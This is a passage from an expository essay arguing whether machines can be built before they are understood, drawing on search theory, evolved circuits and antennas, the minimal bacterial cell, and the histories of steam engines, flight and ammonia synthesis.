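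The size of the blocks matters much more than their number. Ten blocks of ten require at most 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 trials, five blocks of twenty about 5.2 million, and two blocks of fifty about 2 × 10^15, which the fast computer would finish in under a month. With a single block of 100, only the finished design scores anything. A failed test then rules out only one candidate, so no way of choosing the next candidate beats any other. Theory is most valuable in this case. A theory that correctly settles 80 of the 100 choices leaves only 2^20 candidates, about a million, which is few enough to search blindly.

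Deutsch's growing skyscraper fits none of these cases. Every floor improves the builders' score, but the score measures height, which has nothing to do with flight. A searcher who marked her designs with the answer key for a different problem could likewise get all 100 points without coming any closer to what she wants. No amount of searching for better performance at ordinary tasks will produce general intelligence if the two are as unrelated as height and flight, but search may succeed if improvements at those tasks bring designs even slightly closer to it.

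### Trying every program

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to search for solutions without knowing anything about how to find them. His method runs every possible program at once but gives shorter programs more of the computer's time, with a program n bits long getting a fraction 1/2^n. The programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the fractions never add up to more than 1. The computer checks each program's output and stops when one solves the problem.

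Suppose a program n bits long produces a solution in t steps, including the time for the check. It gets 1/2^n of the computer's time, so it finishes by the time the computer has taken about 2^n × t steps in total. Chedid (2017) states this bound in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, and *The program is still there* (2026) describes it as the standard upper limit on the computation needed to search for programs. The factor 2^n depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, so for very large problems Levin's method is as fast as the best program anyone could write, apart from a constant factor.

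Unfortunately, the constant is usually too large for the method to be practical. For a program of 20 bits it is about a million. For 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, it is about 10^30, as in the earlier example, and for 1,000 characters it is about 10^2408. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introduction to the field, concludes that the method is unusable in this form. It also describes practical variants developed by Jürgen Schmidhuber. These start with easy problems and reuse pieces of the programs that solved them, which amounts to finding the blocks one at a time.

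Levin's method also works only if a computer can check solutions. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* explains that this is necessary because an arbitrary program can output anything. Many problems meet this condition. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if they were hard to find. In 2002 Marcus Hutter published a method that searches for mathematical proofs that a program is correct and fast, instead of checking each output. It takes at most five times as long as the best proven time limit, plus overheads that may be even larger than Levin's, and it still requires an exact definition of the problem.

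It is therefore a theorem that nobody needs to understand a checkable solution before finding it. This refutes the strong claim in principle for a large class of problems, but it doesn't make the solutions practical to find. It also doesn't address Deutsch's objection that nobody can specify a test for creativity.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem leaves open

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about search methods and objective functions, the rules that give every candidate a score. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) summarises it, all search methods perform equally well if we average their performance over all possible objective functions. This seems to show that search is never better than guessing.

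A small example shows why. Two yes-or-no choices allow four designs, and if each design scores either 0 or 1, there are 2^4 = 16 ways to assign the scores. Suppose the first design we test scores 1, as it does in eight of the 16 cases. A design that differs from it in only one choice scores 1 in four of those eight cases and 0 in the other four, and so does the design that differs in both choices. The first result therefore gives us no reason to test a similar design next rather than a less similar one.

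With 100 choices, the scores are pure noise in nearly all of the possible assignments, so we learn nothing about the other designs from testing some of them. A theory wouldn't help in such a world any more than search would, though people sometimes cite the theorem as an objection to search. Someone who uses a theory also chooses what to try next based on past results. Averaged over every possible assignment of scores, an expert engineer therefore does no better than someone who picks designs at random.

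Nobody has to solve problems chosen evenly from all possible ones. *Social Algorithms* (2018) points out that some methods can be better than others once we stop averaging over all possible problems, and that real search programs often violate the theorem's other conditions, such as the requirement that they never test the same candidate twice. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions under which the theorem holds and concludes that we can't expect real problems to meet them. Many engineering choices are continuous quantities, such as the length of a wire. For these, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that the theorem fails except in a few cases of little practical importance.

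The theorem shows that a method which beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others. Most methods rely on similar designs having similar scores. This assumption about the world is much weaker than a theory of how the design works, and it can be true even if no one has thought of it.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Sometimes the assumption is false, and the score leads the search away from the right design. Suppose that every right choice in the 100-choice design lowers the score by one point, but the complete design scores a thousand. A searcher who keeps every improvement will almost certainly finish with all 100 choices wrong. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley call such scores deceptive. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes their definition: "A deceptive objective function will *deceive* search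 by actively pointing the wrong way."

One example is a simulated robot in a maze. The experimenters evolve the program that steers the robot, and the obvious score is how close the robot gets to the goal. But the maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the correct route first leads away from it. Under that score, programs that set off along the correct route rank low, so the experimenters discard them and breed from programs whose robots are stuck in the dead ends.

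Lehman and Stanley's solution was to ignore the goal and select programs only for doing something new. Once many robots have ended up in the same dead end, another robot gets no credit for going there. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared selection for novelty with selection for closeness to the goal, over 100 runs per maze. In a very hard maze, selection for novelty succeeded in 85 runs and selection for closeness in none. In the most deceptive maze, novelty succeeded in 48 runs and closeness again in none. Random selection also failed every time in that maze, so novelty search is not just random search. A related method, which favours behaviour that departs from recent trends, succeeded in 99 runs in the very hard maze and 67 in the most deceptive one.

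Another solution is to keep the goal but split the score into many smaller ones. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) does this, for instance by counting the robot's progress separately in each region of the maze. With 16 or 64 separate scores, its method outperformed MAP-Elites, an established method designed to preserve variety.

These experiments weaken Deutsch's argument about the chatbot that gets better scores by changing the subject. He may well be right that the score is deceptive, but people can sometimes get past a deceptive score without understanding the problem. They are much less likely to do so when searching all possible programs, which can be new and useless in endless ways, than in a maze, where a robot can end up in only a limited number of places. The experimenters could also tell when a robot had reached the goal, so they had the final check that Deutsch thinks AGI lacks.

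### A circuit that nobody designed

The same kind of search works on physical hardware. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip at the University of Sussex. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections the user can set. Thompson used 100 of the cells. Their settings took up 1,800 bits, which allows about 10^542 different circuits.

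The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones by itself. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson's computer began with 50 random circuits. It loaded each onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. Then it bred a new generation, mostly from the better circuits, with a few random changes to each. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the highest-scoring one produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best circuit was more or less copying its input. After 650 it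 had begun to respond differently to the two tones, and by about generation 4,100 its output looked perfect. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests.

A quarter of a million tests could cover only a tiny fraction of the 10^542 possible circuits, although many of those circuits might have done the job. The search succeeded because the score gave partial credit. Thompson's earlier experiments, which looked only at whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as "on", had failed. He also had to adjust the new formula to give zero to circuits that merely connected the input to the output. Otherwise they would have earned a little credit by accident, and the search would have got stuck on them. He understood a good deal about how to test the circuit, but he didn't need to know how it would work.

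Thompson later worked out only part of how the circuit worked. When he traced the connections, only about half of the cells had a path to the output. He then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without harming performance, which left 32 cells that mattered. Several of these had no path to the output. Holding one of them constant ruined the circuit, even though no other cell used its signal. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he didn't establish which.

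Thompson argues that human designers would be unlikely to find a circuit like this. To calculate its behaviour, they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. In practice, they divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact until they can understand the result. Insisting on understanding therefore excludes designs that would work. Thompson could not fully explain even these 32 cells, though a defender of the strong claim could object that they are hardly a complex machine.

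The circuit also shows why people might hesitate to rely on such a design. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during the experiment, but imperfectly when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. He suspected that it would fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips are exactly alike. In this experiment he only moved it to a different region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation was almost perfect in the new position, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures. That might produce a more robust circuit without anyone understanding it, but users would still have to test it to find its limits.

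### An antenna bred in a simulator

NASA used evolutionary search to design an antenna for its Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006. The antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The engineers chose the basic form, which was initially a wire antenna with four identical arms. A program then assembled each arm from instructions such as adding a length of wire or turning through an angle. A simulator calculated how well each antenna would send and receive signals in the required directions, and the program bred new designs from the best candidates. A contractor had separately designed a conventional antenna for the mission. Each satellite carried two antennas, so the engineers compared pairs on a mock-up. Two conventional antennas achieved an efficiency of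 38%, one of each kind achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, and the conventional one took about five. The comparison used only one contractor's design, so it doesn't show that search generally produces better antennas than engineers do.

NASA then changed the satellites' orbit, so the antennas also had to cover directions close to their axis. The engineers knew that four symmetrical arms cannot send a signal straight along that axis, so they switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to make accurately, and changed the scoring. Within a month they had a new antenna. NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* adds that the team had used two different evolutionary programs for the original requirements, and both had produced antennas good enough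 to build and test.

Unlike the search on Thompson's chip, this one relied on theory. Physicists have had a governing theory of electromagnetism since the nineteenth century, and the simulator used it to predict how each antenna would perform before anyone built it. The engineers lacked only an explanation of why one particular tangle of wire worked so well, and they did not need one. A good theory makes this kind of search easier because a computer can use it to test designs much faster than people can build them.

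### A living cell with unexplained genes

A bacterium is far more complicated than either device, and biologists have tried to design one both from existing knowledge and by trial and error. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues set out to make a cell with as few genes as possible, so that scientists could eventually work out what every gene does. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium for which they had already made a synthetic genome of 901 genes. Each gene could be kept or removed, which gives 2^901 possible designs, or about 10^271.

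The researchers based their first design on what biochemists had published about the genes and on limited data from experiments that disrupted genes at random. They removed 440 genes that seemed unnecessary. To locate any mistakes, they divided the new genome into eight segments and tested each one in a cell that had the original version of the other seven. Only one of the eight segments produced living colonies, and those grew poorly.

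The team then ran a better disruption experiment. They inserted a short piece of DNA at about 30,000 different places in the genome, one place per cell, and let the cells multiply for more than 40 generations. Cells in which certain genes were disrupted survived at first but gradually disappeared because the others outgrew them. The researchers called these 229 genes quasi-essential. The first design had left out some quasi-essential genes that the cell needed.

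Each of the second design's eight segments worked in an otherwise original genome, but all eight together did not. The main difficulty was pairs of genes that do the same job. A cell can lose either gene but not both, so an experiment that disrupts one gene at a time makes both look unnecessary. This is a small version of the block problem. The team mixed old and new segments and repeated the disruptions, which identified 26 genes to put back. The third design needed further changes to one segment before it produced a living cell, and the fourth worked. The result, JCVI-syn3.0, had 473 genes and a smaller genome than any natural organism that can reproduce independently. Its population doubled in about three hours, compared with one hour for the bacterium the team started with.

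Mutations in the bacteria corrected one of the mistakes. Cells with one of the redesigned segments barely grew for six days, and then patches of faster growth appeared. The researchers found that the faster-growing cells had mutations affecting how an essential gene was switched on. They eventually realised that they had accidentally deleted a control sequence, and restored it.

Both the first design and the later ones combined theory with experiment. The first relied partly on early experimental data, and Hutchison and colleagues blame most of its errors on the poor quality of those data. The later designs relied on biological knowledge, including the idea that genes can back each other up. The team was also removing parts from an organism that already worked, which is much easier than assembling one from nothing. Still, they made a working minimal genome even though, by their own account,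 they had not known enough to design one from first principles.

They could not say exactly what 149 of its 473 genes did. They had no idea what 65 of these did, and knew only the general function of the other 84, such as making an enzyme that acts on some unidentified substance.

Biologists improved the cell anyway. JCVI-syn3.0 tended to grow in long filaments and irregular blobs. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) describes a successor, JCVI-syn3A, for which researchers restored 19 genes, some of unknown function. The new cells were regular spheres and doubled in about two hours. Breuer and colleagues counted 91 genes whose function was unclear among the successor's 452 protein-coding genes. In 2022, Bianchi, Pelletier and colleagues still put the number at about 90 in *Toward the Complete Functional Characterization of a Minimal Bacterial Proteome*.

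*Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that biologists have proposed functions for several dozen of the 149 genes in the original JCVI-syn3.0 whose exact functions were unknown in 2016. The study began with 56 proteins that still had no known function. Comparing their sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins gave clues to the functions of 16, which experiments have yet to confirm. The remaining 40 are still unexplained. Biologists also know only the general type of some of the other 93 of the 149 genes.

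Some of the clues are puzzling. One gene that the cell cannot live without resembles the gene for a bacterial toxin, but has changes that have probably disabled the toxin. Nobody knows what the gene does for a bacterium in a laboratory dish.

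## Historical cases in which the machine came before the theory

Thompson's circuit and the minimal cell came out of laboratories, but some people argue that most great inventions also worked before anyone could explain them. This argument featured in a well-known dispute about AI. In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well but were very poorly understood.

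Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought Ali Rahimi's criticism of the field for lacking theory was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that machines have almost always come before the theories that explain them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics, radio preceded information theory, and the computer preceded computer science. Blaming the field for its lack of theory was, he wrote, "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He thought theory came later because theorists prefer simple phenomena and don't study a complicated one until it has some practical importance. He also thought that insisting on theory had done harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks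 worked well, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical work is important and speeds up progress. He wanted experts to supply simple experiments and theorems so that newcomers could learn what people like LeCun knew by intuition. He never claimed that builders need a theory first, so his position is closer to the weak claim than to Deutsch's.

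People still disagree about the history. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, also describes AI research as alchemical, but he treats it as an exception and says that in traditional sciences reliable technology typically comes from theory. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reports a similar objection from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who says that engineers used existing natural science to build the machines on LeCun's list.

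Gilbert is right about radio. James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied in the 1860s that electromagnetic waves exist, more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves on purpose. Information theory came later, but it explains how much information a signal can carry, not why radio waves exist. Turing likewise described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. LeCun pairs each machine with a later theory and leaves out any earlier ones. Steam and flight are better examples for him, but whether the machine came first still depends on which theory we mean. Industrial ammonia, which he doesn't mention, is a useful third case because chemists had an excellent theory of one half of the problem and almost none of the other.

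### Steam engines and the pressure of the air

In the 1640s the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli showed that the atmosphere has weight and presses on everything beneath it. This pressure can hold up a column of water about 10 metres high, which is why suction pumps fail above that height. In 1690 the French physicist Denis Papin used atmospheric pressure to move a piston. He boiled a little water in a cylinder under the piston and let the steam condense. This left a partial vacuum, so the air outside pushed the piston down. Sharp Giving describes the result as a model steam engine that could raise a weight.

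Thomas Savery's steam pump of 1698 had no piston. According to *History of the steam engine*, it condensed steam to create a partial vacuum, so air pressure pushed water up from below. Another part of its cycle then needed pressurized steam, which was dangerous with the boilers of the time.

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, built an engine in 1712 that avoided high-pressure steam. A pivoted beam connected the piston to heavy pump rods. According to Thermopedia, the weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam at very low pressure filled the cylinder. The steam then condensed, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down and lifted the rods. Several hundred of these engines were in use by the middle of the century.

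Anyone who knew the pressure of the air could have calculated how hard such an engine would pull. The atmosphere presses on every square inch with a force of about 14.7 pounds. The cylinder of Newcomen's 1712 engine was 21 inches across, with an area of about 346 square inches, so a perfect vacuum would have produced a force of about 5,100 pounds, or 2.3 tonnes. Newcomen got less because his vacuum was imperfect. But nobody could have calculated how much coal the engine ought to need. It turned only about 0.5% of its coal's heat into work, and no theory of the time could have shown how poor that was.

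Newcomen's engine was also partly the result of luck. Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who worked on these engines, reported that cold water once broke through a flaw in the cylinder wall during an experiment. The steam condensed at once, and the piston came down so violently that it broke the machine. Newcomen then began to spray water into the cylinder deliberately. According to EBSCO's *Steam Engine is Developed*, this method let later builders make much larger engines.

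Historians disagree about how much Newcomen knew about air pressure. The historian David Wootton, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, complains that most historians of science credit the steam engine to tinkering. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2002), in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, argues, against that view, that inventors needed at least the idea of atmospheric pressure and some knowledge of how water boils and condenses. He compares Europe with China, where a bellows described in 1313 had much the same structure as a steam engine working in reverse. Chinese craftsmen also had good pumps, yet as far as anyone knows they never built an engine, whereas Europeans had working models within about fifty years of Torricelli's demonstration. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show which of the many differences between Europe and China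 was responsible.

The engineer John Smeaton improved Newcomen's engine by changing one part or setting at a time, measuring the performance, and keeping the best values. Operators had already reduced the coal needed for one horsepower-hour of work to 30 pounds, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), and between 1769 and 1772 Smeaton cut it to 17.6 pounds. If a kilogram of coal gives about 30 megajoules of heat, efficiency rose from 0.7% to 1.1%. He had used the same method on water wheels in the 1750s. The mathematician Antoine Parent had calculated in 1704 that a wheel pushed by a stream could capture at most 4/27, or 15%, of its power. Smeaton measured about 30%, so his results were more useful to builders than Parent's incorrect theory.

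James Watt went further because he found what was wasting the heat. While working on a model of Newcomen's engine, he discovered that steam can heat about six times its own weight of cold water to boiling point. Newcomen's engine therefore needed a lot of extra steam to reheat the cylinder after each spray of cold water. In 1765 Watt had the idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. His engines used about half as much coal as Smeaton's best, but he needed 11 years to put the idea into practice. According to a Michigan State University account, this was mainly because nobody could make a large cylinder and piston that fitted closely enough.

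The theory of heat engines came last. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, asked how much work any heat engine could do. Nuvolari (2026) points out in *Innovation as economic history* that Carnot's book followed a debate among engineers about whether high-pressure or low-pressure engines were better. Carnot concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. He was right, although he wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that an engine does not use up, a mistake Rudolf Clausius corrected in 1850. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or 19%. With steam at 200 °C it is 36%. The formula shows that Newcomen's engine was wasting nearly all of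 the work available, and that hotter steam offers more.

Quanta Magazine (2021) takes LeCun's side and calls thermodynamics perhaps the best illustration of knowledge that flows from practice to theory. The example is fair, and the steam engine refutes the claim that we must understand a machine before we can build it, if understanding means having a governing theory of heat engines. But Newcomen's engine was built with some understanding, because people had known for about 70 years what would push its piston.

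### Flight: measurements instead of a theory of lift

People who wanted to fly in 1800 had a badly wrong theory of lift. Mathematicians had derived a rule from Newton's work that the force on a tilted plate grows with the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. At the small angles at which wings work, this rule underestimates lift by a factor of more than ten. By 1845 physicists had the correct equations for the flow of air, but nobody could solve them for a wing, so builders still had no theory they could use.

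Early aeroplane designers had a good idea of what an aeroplane had to do. Around 1800 George Cayley, an English landowner, gave up the flapping wing, which has to lift and propel at once. He proposed a fixed wing to hold the machine up and a separate source of power to push it through the air. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, uses Cayley's proposal as an example of an operational principle, an idea of how a device achieves its purpose. Designers need such a principle before they can begin, but it need not come from science, and it doesn't tell them details such as how large the wing should be.

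Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the lift on curved plates and published his results in 1889. He then made about 2,000 glider flights before a crash killed him in 1896. That year Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unpiloted steam-powered models for more than half a mile. With $50,000 from the War Department, he built a much larger version to carry a pilot. It fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December. Langley blamed the launching catapult, but engineers have also blamed the frame, which was too weak for its size. Doubling every length of an aircraft gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so the models' success was poor evidence that the full-sized machine would fly.

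Wilbur and Orville Wright flew nine days after Langley's second failure. They had begun with other people's numbers, and their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They calculated lift with the formula L = kSV²C, where S is the area of the wing, V its speed through the air, and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. The constant k came from eighteenth-century measurements associated with Smeaton, and its usual value was 0.005 for pounds, square feet and miles per hour. The Wrights concluded that it should be about 0.0033. Their 1903 aeroplane had 510 square feet of wing and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. At 30 miles per hour, with C equal to 0.5, the old constant gives a lift of 1,148 pounds and the new one gives 757. A designer using the old value would have expected plenty of spare lift when there was hardly any.

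The wrong constant explained only part of the shortfall, so the Wrights built a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901 and tested up to 200 small wings. Their balance compared the lift on each wing with the force of the same wind on a set of flat plates, so that errors in k or in the wind speed would cancel out. The tests showed that long, narrow wings work better than short, broad ones. The brothers made the wings of their next glider about six times as long as they were wide, up from about three, and it flew well. But when they tried to turn, the glider sometimes swung the wrong way and slid into the ground, a problem the tunnel could not have shown. They fixed it by making the tail movable.

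The Wrights worked out their own theory of the propeller. They had hoped to borrow one from shipbuilders, but shipbuilders designed propellers by trial and error. The Wrights reasoned that a propeller blade is a wing that travels in a spiral, so they could use their wing tables to calculate the force on each part of the blade. Modern tests of copies have found efficiencies above 75%. The Wrights understood the mechanism before they built the propeller, although their calculations still depended on measured values they could not explain.

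Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia supplied much of the explanation of lift between 1902 and 1906. Air flows faster over the top of a wing than underneath, as though a circular motion had been added to the wind. If Γ is the strength of this circulation, the lift on each metre of wing is ρVΓ, where ρ is the density of the air and V is its speed relative to the wing. Ludwig Prandtl extended the theory to wings of limited length by 1919. In a simple version of his result, the lift at a given small angle is proportional to 1/(1 + 2/A), where A is the ratio of the wing's length to its width. Doubling the ratio from three to six therefore gives 25% more lift. The Wrights had learned from their wind tunnel that the longer wing was better, but Prandtl's formula let designers calculate the gain for wings that nobody had tested.

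LeCun's example is therefore right if "aerodynamics" means a usable theory of lift. Kutta's first paper appeared in 1902, but the Wrights didn't know of it. They did have other knowledge to work from, though. Vincenti argues that engineers have their own kinds of knowledge, including design principles, performance requirements and tables of data, that are not just applied science. He traces the method of varying one quantity at a time back to Smeaton and shows that aircraft designers still depended on it long after Prandtl. In one of his cases, the inventor David Davis offered an aircraft company a wing shape in 1937, derived from a formula with no clear physical basis. It did so well in a wind tunnel that the engineers suspected a fault in the tunnel. Nobody could explain the result, but the company used the wing on the B-24 bomber, of which American factories made more than 18,000. Because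 the engineers didn't understand why the wing did so well, they couldn't tell how much of its advantage in the tunnel would survive on a full-sized aircraft.

### Ammonia: a theory of how much but not how fast

Ammonia is the starting point for most artificial fertiliser. Air is mostly nitrogen, so chemists around 1900 wanted to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen, in the reaction N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃. Engineers had once managed without thermodynamics, but it now guided the design. High pressure favours ammonia because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, which take up less room. A low temperature also favours ammonia because the reaction gives off heat, but it makes the reaction far too slow.

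Fritz Haber, a German chemist, could calculate from measurements and theory how much ammonia nitrogen and hydrogen would yield if they had unlimited time to react. At 500 °C, ammonia would make up about 0.1% of the mixture at ordinary pressure but about 18% at 200 times that pressure. He therefore knew that a high-pressure process was worth attempting before any factory could run one. In 1909 he and Robert Le Rossignol produced a steady trickle of ammonia at high pressure. They used the metal osmium as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up.

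Osmium was too rare for industry, and thermodynamics could not identify a substitute because it predicts a reaction's equilibrium but not its speed. Alwin Mittasch, a chemist at BASF, organised a search. His team put small samples into test reactors and measured the ammonia produced. By 1912 they had run about 6,500 tests on about 2,500 substances. Pure iron was disappointing, but a sample of Swedish iron ore did surprisingly well, and Mittasch guessed that its impurities were responsible. The team then added impurities deliberately and arrived at a catalyst of iron with small amounts of aluminium oxide and compounds of potassium and calcium, though they did not know how it worked.

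His colleague Carl Bosch solved a different problem by finding the mechanism behind it. The steel reactors burst after a few days. Bosch examined the metal and found that hot hydrogen was entering it and removing the carbon that made it strong. He lined the reactors with soft iron, which contains hardly any carbon, and drilled holes in the outer steel so that the hydrogen could escape. The first factory opened in 1913.

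From the 1970s Gerhard Ertl, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2007, worked out what happens on the surface of the iron catalyst in the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. The slow step is splitting the nitrogen molecule into atoms, which then pick up hydrogen one atom at a time. Potassium helps by making the splitting easier. By then, fertilizer made from this ammonia had been helping to feed much of the world for decades.

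Of these cases, this one gives the least support to either extreme. Haber's theory settled the general conditions, which left Mittasch with a search small enough to finish. Without the theory, chemists might have gone on testing catalysts at ordinary pressure, where even a perfect one could yield almost nothing. But they still needed the search to find an affordable catalyst. Ertl's explanation wasn't necessary for success, and it hasn't transformed the catalyst either, as most ammonia plants still use iron ones much like Mittasch's.

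### Do poorly understood techniques stop improving?

Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing the facts about nature that make it work. He calls the second kind of knowledge the technique's epistemic base. When the base is as narrow as it can be, people know only the recipe. He accepts that techniques with a narrow base can be very useful, but argues that they are hard to improve, extend or adapt to new conditions. Before 1750, he says, shipbuilding, firearms and pumps all advanced in bursts and then reached a plateau. People made iron without metallurgy and farmed without organic chemistry, and nobody knew why their methods worked.

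His explanation resembles the mathematics of search, because each thing inventors learn rules out more possibilities they would otherwise have to try. Understanding why a technique works also lets people apply the principle elsewhere. For example, a German metallurgist discovered by accident in the early twentieth century that certain aluminium alloys harden over several days after being heated and rapidly cooled. Aircraft makers used these alloys long before anyone could explain the hardening. Using electron microscopes, metallurgists eventually saw that very fine particles form inside the metal, and they applied the same principle to strengthen many other alloys.

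The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) credits Mokyr, who received half of that year's Nobel prize in economics, with showing that inventions keep leading to further inventions only when people have scientific explanations of why things work. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) reports that incomes in Sweden and Britain hardly grew between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, despite windmills and the printing press. Since the early nineteenth century, industrialised countries have grown by almost 2% a year, which doubles incomes within a working life. Mokyr attributes the difference to closer contact between people who studied nature and people who made things, together with skilled craftsmen and a society willing to accept change.

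Historians have raised several objections to Mokyr's thesis. Nuvolari recalls the long-standing view that science contributed very little to the early Industrial Revolution, and quotes Donald Cardwell's remark that its textile machines contained nothing "that would have puzzled Archimedes". Mokyr replies that useful knowledge is much broader than science and includes craftsmen's experience and even folk knowledge. This broad definition makes his thesis more plausible but harder to test. The blog post *An unpopular, critical take on Mokyr's Econ Nobel Prize* argues that a supporter could explain away almost any unfavourable evidence. It cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who studied 79 early British inventors and industrialists and found that about half had some connection to the scientific world. These connections mattered in steam but not much in textiles and metals, which were more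 important to the economy at the time.

Allen himself argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned fuel were profitable in Britain long before they were elsewhere. If he is right, some plateaus ended because prices changed, not because anyone learned why the machines worked. Newcomen's wasteful engine made sense beside a coal mine, where fuel cost almost nothing. Nuvolari thinks Allen's and Mokyr's accounts may both be partly true.

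Maxine Berg and Liliane Hilaire-Pérez give more credit to artisans, who improved techniques by copying and adjusting one another's work. Mokyr (2007), in *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution*, answers that Europe had been full of skilled artisans for centuries without an industrial revolution. France also had many of them, but for decades it seemed unable to build steam engines on its own. Mokyr acknowledges that Newcomen was an artisan. In *Bottom-up or top-down* (2018), he calls the choice between scientists and craftsmen a red herring because both were necessary.

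The steam engine fits his thesis only in part. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, notes that more than half a century passed before anyone brought a fundamental improvement to Newcomen's engine into commercial use, which looks like a plateau. But progress resumed well before anyone had a theory of heat engines. Between 1811 and the early 1840s, engineers in Cornwall more than tripled the average work they got from a bushel of coal. They raised the steam pressure and published monthly reports that let them compare their engines. Carnot's book appeared in the middle of this period but had little influence on them. Theory helped later, when Rudolf Diesel set out to get closer to Carnot's limit and by 1897 had an engine that was about 26% efficient, more than any steam engine of the time.

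Mokyr allows that a brilliant mechanic like Watt could do a lot without a full explanation, and that systematic measurement lets people get around limited understanding, though less efficiently than good theory would. But he thinks electromagnetic telegraphs, organic chemistry and steam turbines required formal science. A technique may also stop improving because its design is already close to the best available, as the ammonia catalyst suggests, since it has changed little since Ertl explained it. Mokyr's evidence therefore supports the part of the weak claim about improvement, but as a tendency with many exceptions. It counts against the strong claim, because a technique that stops improving for lack of understanding has already been built without it.

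### The attempts that left no record

LeCun's list and the three cases above consist of inventions that succeeded. Because of this survivorship bias, we can't use them, or the example of bread, to estimate how often building without theory works. We know about Langley's failure because he was famous and spent public money in front of reporters. An unknown mechanic whose flying machine collapsed in a barn probably left no trace.

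The three cases also can't show what would have happened if the builders had known more or less. Somebody might still have built Newcomen's engine without Torricelli's work, but later, and a correct theory of lift in 1850 might have led to aeroplanes decades sooner. Historians can compare countries, as Mokyr does with Europe and China, but they can't repeat a period of history without a particular idea to see what changes.

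Alchemy is a reminder that a list of successes leaves out the failures. Alchemists made many useful discoveries, as *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* observes, but they also spent centuries trying to turn cheaper metals into gold, which no chemical process can do. The Nobel Prize's account of Mokyr's work groups perpetual motion machines with alchemy as projects that people with enough knowledge of nature would have recognised as futile. Inventors submitted so many of these machines to the Paris Academy of Sciences that in 1775 it refused to examine any more, so nobody knows how many people kept trying.

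## Projects whose principles were known in advance: Apollo, Mars and fusion

Inventors could waste their lives on perpetual motion because they had no way to calculate that it would fail. People who want to fly to other planets have been able to make that kind of calculation since 1903, when the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation, four decades before any rocket reached space.

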